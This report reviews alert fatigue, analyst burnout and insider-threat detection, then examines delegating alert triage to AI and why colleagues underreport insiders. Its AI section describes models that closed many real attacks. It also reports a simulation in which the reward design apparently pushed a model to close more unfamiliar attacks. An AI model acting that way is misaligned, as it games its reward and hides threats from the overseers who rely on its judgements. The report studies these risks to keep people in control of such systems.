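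But precision fell mostly because the 86% group had more false alarms to judge and fewer real alerts to find. Its volunteers were no worse at dismissing a false alarm. The averages in the table imply that they wrongly escalated about 23% of false alarms, compared with about 28% in the 50% group.

The time difference is better evidence of a change in behaviour. Volunteers in the 86% group took 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. Bliss's work suggests that people spend longer checking an unreliable system. Layman and Roden also suggest that seven real alarms may be too few for volunteers to learn what a real one looks like.

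The sensitivity result does not show that analysts cope well with false alarms. Each volunteer saw only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered sensitivity by 14 percentage points, and a moderate decline could easily go undetected in a study of this size. All the volunteers finished within an hour, which is hardly long enough to get bored or to lose faith in a tool. Sawyer and Hancock, whose phishing experiment Layman and Roden discuss, found that rarity made people worse at detecting malicious emails, but only when 99% of emails were harmless. The share of false alerts in the firm of 20,000 is even higher, at 99.8%.

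### What analysts mean by a false positive

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one lead analyst's figure for the share of alarms that are false positives. The analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". The researchers first surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often flagged security events that had not happened and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 people in seven centres, mostly in the UK, including five centres that monitored networks for other organisations.

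The interviewees used "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the software reports a security event that didn't happen. In what one incident responder called a benign trigger, the software correctly finds what it was built to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it or has decided to accept it. One manager described a rule that flags old, vulnerable versions of the programming language Java. The rule is always right, and it fires constantly because many companies run them. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how often the software is wrong.

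The distinction may also help explain a disagreement in the research. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) note that most studies of these centres report complaints about false positives, while Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not see false positives as a primary problem. Analysts who regard the Java alerts as correct but pointless might give either answer, depending on how an interviewer phrases the question.

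False alarms call for repairing the rule that misfired, while benign triggers call for knowledge of the business. One team spent time investigating a large flow of data to another company before discovering that its customer had just bought that company. An analyst elsewhere had learned to check where a customer's offices were, because a silent network on a Friday is normal in Dubai.

Most insider-threat alerts for unusual copying are probably benign triggers. The engineer with the new laptop, for example, really did copy the files. A better detector can't remove that alert unless it has information about the laptop, and the person who knows is usually her manager. Labeling an alert "benign" is also riskier here than in the Java example. A scan can confirm which version of Java a machine runs, but the harmless explanation for copied files often comes from the person who copied them, as it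 did when Google closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding.

The interviewees also said they came to distrust tools that gave a one-line description and hid the reason for an alarm. They thought more highly of rules that combined several sources, especially rules they had written themselves for the network they were watching.

### Burnout and turnover

Burnout usually means exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a feeling of achieving nothing. The best account of how it develops in security operations centres comes from researchers who worked in them. For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues studied one corporate centre for six months, then checked their explanation against field notes from a university's centre. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) draws on four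 years in five centres, where computer science students worked as analysts while making observations, as an anthropologist had trained them to do.

The fieldworkers expected urgent detective work but were bored. The first burned out within weeks. He handled at least 15 malware events a day and spent about ten minutes on each, searching 70 gigabytes of daily logs to find which machine was involved and when. Managers had to justify the centre's budget, so they counted closed tickets, and analysts learned that a difficult case would only lower their counts.

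Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain burnout as a cycle. Managers don't give unskilled analysts access or discretion. Without discretion, analysts follow the written procedure even when a case doesn't fit it. They learn little from this, so their skills stay low and managers still see no reason to trust them. Giving analysts more interesting work or promoting the few who qualify doesn't help much if the cycle continues for everyone else. A manager can break the cycle by giving analysts slightly more authority than their record justifies and adding more as they improve.

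The researchers also built a tool that gathered the log data automatically and cut the ten-minute search to ten seconds. It relieved the analysts, but the manager saw how easy the tool was and assigned malware response to a compliance analyst who was not trained for it and did not want to do it. The researchers then redesigned the tool with his help. The account is based on close observation in a few workplaces, without a comparison group or a count of missed attacks, so it explains burnout better than it measures the harm.

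More recent work suggests that cynicism matters more than exhaustion when people think about leaving. *Cyber Exodus* (Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 354,861 posts from five Reddit forums, using a language model to label four symptoms of burnout. One symptom, mental distance, means no longer believing that the work is worthwhile. Among posts that showed only this symptom, 40.7% also mentioned leaving, compared with 20.8% of those that showed only exhaustion. Complaints about too few staff or resources were associated with exhaustion but not with mental distance. If that holds in the workplace, hiring another analyst may help exhausted analysts but do little for those who think the alerts are pointless.

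The percentages describe posts, and nobody knows how many of the writers left. Three-quarters of the posts come from a forum for system administrators in general. Mental distance is hard to identify, and the two people who checked the labels often disagreed about it.

### Why vendor figures are weak

Many articles on alert fatigue quote much higher and neater numbers. The claim that more than 70% of analysts are burned out comes from a poll of 468 analysts, according to Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout*. Tines, which published the poll, sells software that automates security work. Such figures also appear in research. *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) begins its abstract with the 71% figure. It also cites a poll for the security company Devo, in which 83% of respondents said that burnout had caused them or someone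 in their department to make an error that led to a breach. Dozens of respondents from one large department could have been describing the same breach, and each had to guess that burnout was the cause.

Academic surveys are not always stronger. *Human Performance in Security Operations* (Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, 2025) used established burnout questionnaires, but only 19 people took part, 18 of them chief information security officers. On average, about seven people answered each burnout question.

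Another problem with vendor figures on alert volume is that "alert" has no fixed meaning. The practitioners who advised Alahmadi and colleagues used it for the output of a single tool and used "alarm" for a notice that combines several alerts. A firm could truthfully report a huge number of alerts and a small number of alarms. Vendors benefit from the larger count, and respondents usually estimate from memory. Measurements from real systems are better but rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite one from a single large centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks.

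### How insider work differs

Insider analysts investigate their coworkers, whereas network analysts mostly investigate machines and strangers, and this probably changes which mistakes they prefer to make. In Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, analysts who served outside customers raised too many alarms because they feared looking incompetent if they missed something. An insider analyst who escalates an alert may start an inquiry into someone they eat lunch with, so they have a reason to accept the first innocent explanation. Others may escalate too readily, particularly when they dislike the person or the person's background makes them seem foreign.

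Insider-threat alerts are also harder to verify than network-security alerts. An infected laptop usually contains some evidence of the infection, but an analyst who closes a case about copied files may never learn whether the person stole them. People can't improve their judgement without knowing when they were wrong, and experience may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Network-security analysts have this problem too, but less severely.

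Insider inquiries can last for months, but the laboratory work on attention covers minutes and hours, so it provides little evidence about an investigator who has spent half a year on one person. Though this is not a research finding, it is reasonable to worry that by then the investigator may have settled on a theory, forgotten why an early lead was dropped, or handed the file to a successor who reads only the summary.

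### Practices and their support

The best first step is probably to gather the context before an analyst opens an alert. The software should show, in plain words, why it raised the alert, along with the flagged person's role, current projects and any stored weak signals. Sundaramurthy and colleagues showed with their tool that this can save a great deal of time, and the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed asked for the same kind of help. Neither study measured whether analysts then caught more real cases.

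When analysts close an alert, they should record whether it was a false alarm, real activity with a harmless reason, or unresolved. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend separating the first two, so that the right person can fix the rule or add the missing context. The unresolved category is an addition for insider work, where analysts who couldn't find an explanation would otherwise have to write "benign". Analysts should also record who confirmed a harmless reason, and this should be someone other than the person under review.

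A team can easily divide the day's reviewing into blocks of about 40 minutes with other work in between. The evidence that attention fades over time is old and consistent, but it comes mainly from tasks with signals that appear only briefly, so the benefit for alert review may be small.

Rare cases are harder to address. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, improved detection. It also increased false alarms, which in insider-threat work would mean more innocent colleagues under suspicion. A safer version is to practise on old or invented cases away from the live queue. An experiment by Dutt and colleagues, summarised by Layman and Roden, offers some support for this. People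 who trained on a set in which 52% of the alarms were real later did better on a new set than people who trained on one in which 12% were real.

A second reviewer may help if the two work independently. If each catches 70% of real cases and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. The true gain is smaller because both see the same screen and work in the same office, so their mistakes will be related. Reviewing everything twice would also take the firm another five hours a day. A team could instead send a second person a random sample of dismissed alerts, plus every dismissal that would cause serious harm if wrong, without showing them the first decision. It could also plant fake cases (seeded tests), but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

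Managers should stop rewarding the number of alerts closed. The fieldwork shows how that count discourages careful work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found in a laboratory study that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward. Managers should not offer a bonus for each insider caught, because it would pay analysts to suspect people, but they can assess the quality of reasoning in a sample of closed cases.

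Analysts also need some control over their work and feedback on its results. They could spend part of each week improving rules or helping with inquiries, and learn the outcome of cases they escalated where confidentiality allows. This suggestion follows from the fieldwork and fits the Reddit results on cynicism, though neither tested it. Giving the dull work to AI might also help, but the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that they would rely on it too much and miss attacks.

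In a long inquiry, the investigator can write down at the start what evidence would justify closing the case. Someone new to the case can also read the whole file every month or so, though no experiment supports either practice.

### Signs of trouble

Managers can't count on analysts to tell them when their attention is failing. Mehjabin and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of security practitioners said they were unlikely to report stress or burnout to management. The analyst team's own records may show that attention is failing before anyone reports it.

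Shrinking review times may be a sign of lost attention, but they can also mean that an analyst is learning. Both groups in Layman and Roden's experiment sped up, and the researchers could not tell whether the volunteers were learning or getting tired. A manager can find out by having someone else review twenty recently dismissed alerts without seeing the first analyst's notes. *Beyond detection rate* argues that a detection rate alone can't separate lost attention from a growing reluctance to escalate, so it helps to count unnecessary escalations as well as misses.

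Identical closing notes can also have an innocent cause. If the same backup job sets off the same alert every Monday, the notes ought to match, and the team should write an exception for that job. But if alerts about thirty different people all end with "normal business activity", the manager should ask what the analyst looked at.

A third sign is that analysts dismiss every alert of one type. After 300 dismissals in a row, the type will seem worthless, but by the usual rule of thumb up to 1% of such alerts could still be real, six times the average for the firm of 20,000. An analyst would need nearly 1,900 dismissals in a row, about nine months of the firm's entire alert budget, to conclude that a type was less useful than average, and the conclusion would hold only if somebody had examined each alert properly.

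The most serious sign of alert fatigue is a rule that someone has switched off without telling anyone. An analyst may write a filter during a busy week and forget it, and the team may then mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of threats. Each suppression should have an owner, a written reason and an expiry date, and the team should regularly check that rules that have produced no alerts still work. A second person should approve each suppression, because analysts are insiders too and could otherwise switch off a rule that would have caught them.

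## Giving part of the review to AI

Language models can now search logs, draft closing notes and judge whether an alert matters. Handing over this work could relieve overloaded analysts, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice something wrong. How much a team should hand over depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether anyone would notice its mistakes.

### Steps of delegation

Once an alert exists, AI can take on six tasks. The table lists them in order of rising delegation.

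| What the AI does | What a person still checks |
|---|---|
| Groups duplicate alerts | Each group, though perhaps not every alert in it |
| Adds context, such as the employee's role and projects | The alert and all the evidence |
| Ranks the alerts | The ones near the top |
| Writes a summary | The summary, and the evidence if there is time |
| Recommends closing or pursuing | The recommendation, before accepting it |
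| Closes the alert | Nothing, unless someone samples closed alerts later |

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar five-level scale, from manual work to full autonomy. It matches each level to a human role and a required degree of trust, and illustrates the scheme in a simulated network.

In practice, ranking or summarising alerts can also decide their outcome. If 200 alerts arrive in a day and an analyst has time for ten, software that ranks them has in effect closed the other 190. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system in which one call to a language model chooses which searches to run on the logs and a second summarises the results. A third rules the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for another round of searches.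 The third call receives only the summary, so its verdict cannot take into account a suspicious login that the summary leaves out. An analyst who reads only the summary would miss the login too. The system judged alerts more accurately than the same models did without the searches, but the test used logs from two half-hour periods and no analysts took part.

### Speed and correct decisions

Most research in this area tests the AI without the analyst. Only a few of the 87 main studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed had evidence from working security centres. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) still describes the use of AI agents for the first decision, whether to close or escalate an alert, as largely underexplored.

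The best field study is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), in which two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for fourteen months and built an AI assistant. The assistant searches the logs, looks up addresses and devices, and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 live tickets that they chose themselves, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

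Analysts reused at least part of the assistant's draft text in 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Many disagreements arose because the assistant lacked local knowledge. It marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same traffic pattern, which is normal on a network where students run their own devices.

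Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its most frequent users 30–50% of the time per ticket. They measured the time with the assistant but relied on analysts' own estimates of the time without it, so the saving is uncertain. It is also unknown whether decisions improved, because no independent reviewer checked the tickets.

Banstola and colleagues describe two other studies with real analysts. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months, and found that they mostly wanted help interpreting data and writing. Kramer and colleagues studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, but working with a model could save analysts effort and make the summaries more readable. Microsoft did measure speed and accuracy separately, in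 a randomised trial of its Security Copilot, but the 149 participants were novices and Microsoft sells the product.

Tests of AI alone do count correct decisions, but overall accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter most. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 97.1% of the alerts in one dataset of five real attacks and 30 false alerts. Its only mistake was missing an attack, so its sensitivity was 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same sensitivity but an accuracy of 88.6%, because it also misjudged three false alerts. Newer models may do better, but five attacks are too few to show it reliably.

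Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models that closed alerts by themselves in a simulated company of 200 people. The attacks included insiders misusing privileged access and thefts of model weights. The models removed about 90% of the false alerts they saw, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks, leaving analysts no other alert that would reveal those attacks.

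If those rates held for the firm of 20,000 and its yearly copying check, false alerts would fall from 200 to 20, and the number of insiders caught would fall from 3.6 to between 2.0 and 2.5. Precision would rise from 1.8% to about 10%. The team could also reduce alerts by raising the detector's threshold, so the AI is worth using as a filter only if a higher threshold would miss more insiders for the same reduction in alerts.

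Canale got better results when fixed rules decided first which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score, and certain severe signals, went straight to analysts. The rules sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to analysts whatever the model decided, so they provided most of the protection. Google's Gemini 4 then cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks, though it lost four in a further set of simulations. A real insider-threat team should expect different numbers, because the simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day and Canale designed the system under test.

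### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it causes people to follow wrong advice or to miss problems because the machine did not flag them. In alert review, both errors can lead to missed cases, which are hard to count.

The university study's published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts and downgraded eight of its 30 malicious ones. The analysts may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless, but the counts would be the same if they had never checked a benign verdict.

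Results from experiments outside security differ on how strong the bias is. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that much of the evidence comes from paid online workers who had no knowledge of the subject and no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing their real work found weak bias or none.

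Experts still make these mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. In 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

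Some groups may resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the odds of following it were about 60% lower in the West Point group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. The groups differ in many other ways, so training may not explain the result.

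Some evidence supports two changes to how the AI's output is displayed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Easy checking mattered to the university analysts, who used the assistant on only three tickets in its first four weeks, when it described its search results in text. After the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, which the model could not invent, the analysts used it on 105 tickets in about nine weeks.

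An insider-threat team can copy both ideas by showing the analyst the original log entries and asking for a provisional verdict first. The provisional verdict takes extra time, so it may be best to keep it for alerts where a wrong closure would do serious harm.

### Confidence scores

AI tools often show a confidence score beside a verdict. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the alerts marked 70% turn out to be real. Even with a well-calibrated score, the analyst still has to decide whether 70%, or 7%, is enough to justify a closer look. That depends on how harmful it would be to miss a real threat or to investigate a false alarm.

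Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that takes these costs into account. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C_FN the cost of closing a real case and C_FP the cost of pursuing a false one. Closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average, and pursuing it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Pursuing is the cheaper choice when p is above

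t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who closes an alert scored at 20% is making a mistake, although 20% sounds low.

At a precision of 1.8%, the firm's copying alerts are worth reviewing only if missing an insider is about 56 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when a false alarm takes half an hour of an analyst's time, but less obvious when it leads to an interview that frightens an innocent employee. The threshold for questioning somebody should therefore be much higher than the threshold for reading a log.

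Chowdhury and Tanvir also claim that badly matched confidence displays make analysts miss more attacks, but no analyst saw a display. They applied three rules to two standard classifiers' scores on a public network-traffic dataset. The baseline rule escalated alerts at 50%, the rule for an "over-trusting" analyst at 70%, and the proposed rule at 9%, using calibrated scores. Raising a threshold from 50% to 70% can never catch more attacks, and lowering it to 9% will usually catch more, so the results mainly reflect the chosen thresholds. A further safety rule escalates any alert between 45% and 55%, but the 9% threshold already escalates those alerts. They outline a study with people, but until someone runs it, the effect of confidence displays on real triage is mostly a guess.

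Insider-threat teams also have too few real cases to check calibration. With four insiders, the firm could not tell whether alerts rated 70% likely to be real were real 70% of the time. A confidence figure may even be meaningless. The small language models Canale trained on labelled alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example had that number. It would be more honest to replace the figure with counts of how many alerts of the same type people have examined and how many proved real.

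### When closures become training labels

Analysts' closures can become training data for the software that filters later alerts. This works well if the closures are correct, but if alert fatigue has led analysts to dismiss real cases, the software learns to dismiss similar ones.

Suppose the firm's analysts review 2,500 alerts in a year, four of them real. Two of the four involve people who stole files from their own projects, and a tired analyst closes both as normal work. The team then trains a model on the year's closures. The labels are 99.9% accurate, but half of the real cases are mislabeled. The model learns that copying from one's own project is harmless and starts to close such alerts before anyone sees them.

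The following year, another employee steals files from his own project, and the model closes the alert. If the team also trains on the model's closures, the next version's training data will include one more theft labeled as harmless copying. Analysts have fewer alerts to review, and when the team tests the model on the first year's labels, it flags both of the cases marked as real. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 100%, although it is really 50%.

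Nobody seems to have measured this whole cycle in a working team, but Canale's simulation shows a related weakness. Canale tuned the detection rules on a period of harmless activity, suppressing alerts that fired often during it. The complete system found 88% of attacks of the types used for tuning but only 17% of attacks of other types. The simulation's labels were correct, and wrong ones would presumably make the problem worse. For example, if an insider was already stealing during the learning period, his thefts might be added to the exceptions.

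The way a team rewards a model during training can also encourage it to close alerts. Canale gave one model a point for closing a false alert and took one away for closing an attack. Sending an attack to review earned half a point, and sending a false alert to review earned nothing. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Almost all insider alerts are below 0.4, so under these rewards the model would score best by closing nearly all of them. In all six training runs, the share of attacks of unfamiliar types that the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale thinks the rewards explain this increase but could not test it directly.

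A team can reduce the danger by training only on closures that somebody confirmed with evidence from outside the alert, leaving out unresolved cases and the model's own closures. When the team discovers a missed case, it should correct the old label and retrain the model, as Google would have needed to do after it reopened the inquiry into Linwei Ding. The team should also have a person review a random sample of automatically closed alerts, or it will have little chance of finding the model's mistakes.

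### Advice for nuclear sites

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) gives advice on AI in insider-threat work at nuclear sites. It argues that organisations should never use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because real cases are too rare for accurate predictions and false accusations do serious damage. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy, published the report on 27 May 2026, though it is dated September 2025.

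They accept AI as a source of information, provided a person investigates every alert about behaviour before anyone acts on it. A written policy should say who may make decisions based on the software's output, and should require more documentation as risk scores rise. The software should show which behaviour triggered an alert and keep that separate from its own inferences. Since it may mistake cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour for warning signs, several people with different backgrounds should review its alerts. Sites should also keep and practise their traditional monitoring so staff do not lose the skill.

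The report's discussion of software that gives each person a trustworthiness score is hard to reconcile with the ban on prediction. Baweja and colleagues see some promise in this software because financial companies score borrowers. Lenders can check their scores against many defaults, but a nuclear site has almost no thefts to check against. Baweja and colleagues concede that these systems may never perform well enough to use.

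The recommendations rest on a literature review, a survey of commercial products and the team's discussions. Three staff members prepared the report, and team members assessed the risks separately before agreeing on a common view. The team did not test the advice at a nuclear site or with analysts. The argument against prediction is strong because it follows from the low base rate of insider threats. The checklists reflect sensible professional judgement, but nobody has shown that sites that follow them catch more insiders or accuse fewer innocent people.

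James Shappell, director of the insider-threat analysis centre at the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said that the agency uses AI to find risks earlier and also stressed the importance of keeping a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk. That phrase could mean an investigator who reads every log or an official who approves a list, so without more detail it is unclear how much of the review people do.

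### Leak hunts and summaries about colleagues

OpenAI has reportedly used its own model to look for employees who leak information. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a story from The Information, which cited one unnamed person. According to that person, security staff give a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the account, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

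Even if the account is right, access is weak evidence of leaking. If 300 people could open a file and one of them leaked it, each has on average a 1 in 300 chance of being the source. The leaker may also have heard the information in conversation and never opened the file. A model that has to name possible sources could still write a persuasive paragraph about three people based on such evidence.

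Fluent writing can make weak evidence look stronger, and the consequences are worse when the subject is a person. The university assistant made one clear error of this kind when an alert's reference notes linked to a malware sample and it wrote as though that malware were on the computer.

Suppose instead that an alert about copied files comes with a note that departing employees often take documents, and the summary includes the claim that a named engineer is preparing to leave. No scan can disprove that claim, but her manager may start to treat her as disloyal, and the claim may stay in her file after the case closes.

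A summary about a person can also imply a motive without stating one. "She received a poor review on Monday and copied 400 files on Thursday" contains two facts, but their order suggests revenge. Her manager may have asked for the files on Wednesday, and that request may not appear in the logs. Readers who know her may fill the gap with their opinion of her, which is much less likely to happen when the summary is about a server.

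A summary about a colleague should therefore list dated events with links to the records, and name the innocent explanations that nobody has checked yet. It should leave out motive and character. Having the software hide the colleague's name until the reviewer needs it also seems a reasonable precaution, though it may be hard in a small office.

### Which alerts may close without a person

Insider-threat teams have less to gain from automatic closure than network-security teams. One analyst can manage the firm's ten alerts a day, and AI that gathers context could save some time without closing any alerts. Automatic closure becomes more attractive if the team lowers its detector's threshold and needs help with the extra alerts.

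Software can reasonably close an exact duplicate of an alert that is already open. It can also close an alert when a record that the flagged person cannot change confirms a harmless cause. If the IT department's records show that it replaced an engineer's laptop, and the files went only from the old machine to the new one, an analyst has little to add. An analyst also has little to add to an alert about a password left in code once a scan confirms that the employee has removed it.

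Other alerts should always reach a person. These include alerts about a touched decoy, unusual access to the organisation's most valuable files, and any other high-confidence alert. They also include any alert about someone who has been reported by a colleague or who can change the monitoring rules. If the only harmless explanation comes from the person under suspicion, a human should decide whether to believe it. Fixed rules should send these alerts to an analyst before a model can close them, as in Canale's safer design.

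Automatically acting against an employee needs stricter limits than automatically closing an alert. In Canale's simulation, a system that acted on the model's verdicts contained attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 attacks instead of 32, and two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. In insider-threat work, each of those two actions could lock an innocent colleague out of work for the day.

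An analyst who accepts an AI recommendation to close an alert is normally responsible for the closure. That is fair only if the analyst had the time and evidence to disagree, and a manager who expects 200 closures a day shares responsibility for the ones nobody examined. When software closes an alert alone, the manager who approved the closure rule should be responsible for any error. The rule should list that manager's name and the model version, and it should expire when the model changes so that someone has to test and approve it again. If no manager will sign the rule, a person should review the alerts.

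## Finding out why colleagues stay silent

Some insiders never set off an alert worth reading, but most of them work beside people who see them every day and often say nothing. Underreporting is the gap between the reportable events that occur and those that reach the security team. The team can't measure this gap from its own records. To close it, the team needs to know why people stay silent, because a remedy for one reason may not address another.

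### Five steps to a report

In 1970 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published a model of when bystanders intervene. A bystander has to notice an event, interpret it as a problem, take responsibility for acting, know what to do, and do it. A bystander who fails at any step won't help. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024) applies the model to employees who see something that might threaten their organisation's security.

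| Step | What can go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The insider works alone at night | Supervision, or software |
| Interpret | The conduct has an ordinary explanation | Concrete examples of what matters and why |
| Take responsibility | Everyone assumes that somebody else has spoken up | A plain rule about who must report what |
| Know how | The rules name several offices | One well-known contact |
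| Act | The witness fears the result, or expects none | Protection, measured responses and feedback |

Suppose that in one organisation 80% of people get through each of the five steps. Only 33% of events then lead to a report, and perfecting any one step would raise that to just 41%. In a second organisation, 90% of people get through each of the first four steps but only half get through the last, so 33% of events again lead to a report. Perfecting the last step there would double the rate to 66%, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 50%. The two organisations need different remedies even though their reporting rates are the same.

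People don't go through the steps so neatly. Someone who dreads the consequences of reporting may decide that the event was probably nothing, and then sincerely give that interpretation as their reason for staying silent. The model is still useful for ruling out remedies. The intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him at Google knew what she had done, but she apparently thought of it as a favour, so an anonymous hotline would have made no difference to her.

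### A fake recruiter on LinkedIn

MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 field experiment that measured what employees did, which is rare in this subject. Psychologists posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The three messages were based on ones that real adversaries had used, and each went clearly further than the one before. The psychologists then invited people who had reported the messages, and people who hadn't, to a one-hour security interview with open questions and a 109-item questionnaire about their attitudes, emotions and decisions.

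Most of the employees in the experiment reported nothing, but sources differ on the reporting rate. MITRE puts it at "no more than 39%", while Caputo and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, give 35%. Neither explains the difference. One guess is that one calculation left out about 30 people who never opened a message. If 105 employees reported the messages, that would be 35% of all 300 but 39% of 269.

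The experiment measured reports about a stranger's approach, although MITRE calls these "insider threat incidents". Nobody who reported the recruiter risked a friendship or a colleague's career, so loyalty can't explain the silence, and neither can some of the other reasons people give for protecting colleagues. But a stranger's message is easy to ignore. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025) describes a survey in which 77% of respondents had received connection requests from strangers, so one more may seem hardly worth mentioning. Reporting rates for colleagues could be lower than 39% or, for something as alarming as a knife in the car park, much higher.

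Interviewing both the employees who reported and those who stayed silent was a good idea that other organisations should copy, because it lets them check whether a suspected cause of silence is more common among the silent. If 60% of each group say they feared retaliation, for example, fear is unlikely to be the main cause. MITRE found statistical differences between reporters and non-reporters in attitudes, intentions and behaviour, though its public summary doesn't say what they were. This method still depends on candour, because an employee facing a security interviewer has a good reason to say he never saw the message.

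### What people will report about a colleague

The most detailed evidence about colleagues comes from the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC). For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies. PERSEREC staff also held focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers at two military sites and an intelligence agency. Security contacts at each site invited the participants, so they may have been more favorable to reporting than most.

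Defence Department guidelines at the time listed thirteen areas of concern about people with security clearances. Some, such as foreign influence and security violations, had an obvious link to spying. Others included debt, drinking, sexual behaviour and mental illness. Supervisors said they accepted a duty to report foreign contacts, security violations, unexplained wealth, theft of credit cards, misuse of computers and violence at work. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble, emotional problems or sexual behaviour. One supervisor thought that for every report about alcohol or mental health, a hundred cases went unreported. Coworkers made roughly the same distinction between what they would and wouldn't report.

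People stayed silent partly because they didn't see what a colleague's divorce had to do with national security. They also distrusted what would happen after a report. Supervisors felt they knew their staff better than the security office did and would lose control of a case once they handed it over. One joked, "With Security, it's the death penalty!" Several preferred human resources, which had a range of milder responses.

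One supervisor did speak up, during a routine reinvestigation of a woman she thought should not hold a clearance. It took her a lot of nerve, and officials dismissed what she said. Soon afterwards, the woman had a complete breakdown. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before doing anything like that again.

Wood and Marshall-Mies also review records of what colleagues disclose when investigators ask them directly. In a sample of 4,721 reinvestigation files from four agencies, coworkers gave relevant information in 1% of the Defense Department cases where investigators interviewed them. Supervisors did so in 3% and former spouses in 16%, though investigators rarely spoke to former spouses. The low rate for coworkers doesn't show that they withheld information, because 99% of the employees may have done nothing worth mentioning.

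A better measure is the share of people who saw wrongdoing and reported it. In 1992 the US Merit Systems Protection Board asked 13,432 federal employees about the previous year. Of the 281 who had seen someone use an official position for personal gain, 35% had reported it. The reporting rate was 37% among the 140 who had seen theft of government property, 53% among the 47 who had seen theft of government funds, and 78% among the 23 who had seen bribery. This fits what the focus groups told PERSEREC, that people report what they consider serious. However, the bribery figure depends on only about 18 people who reported, and respondents may have said they reported something when they had not.

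### Friends, bosses and contractors

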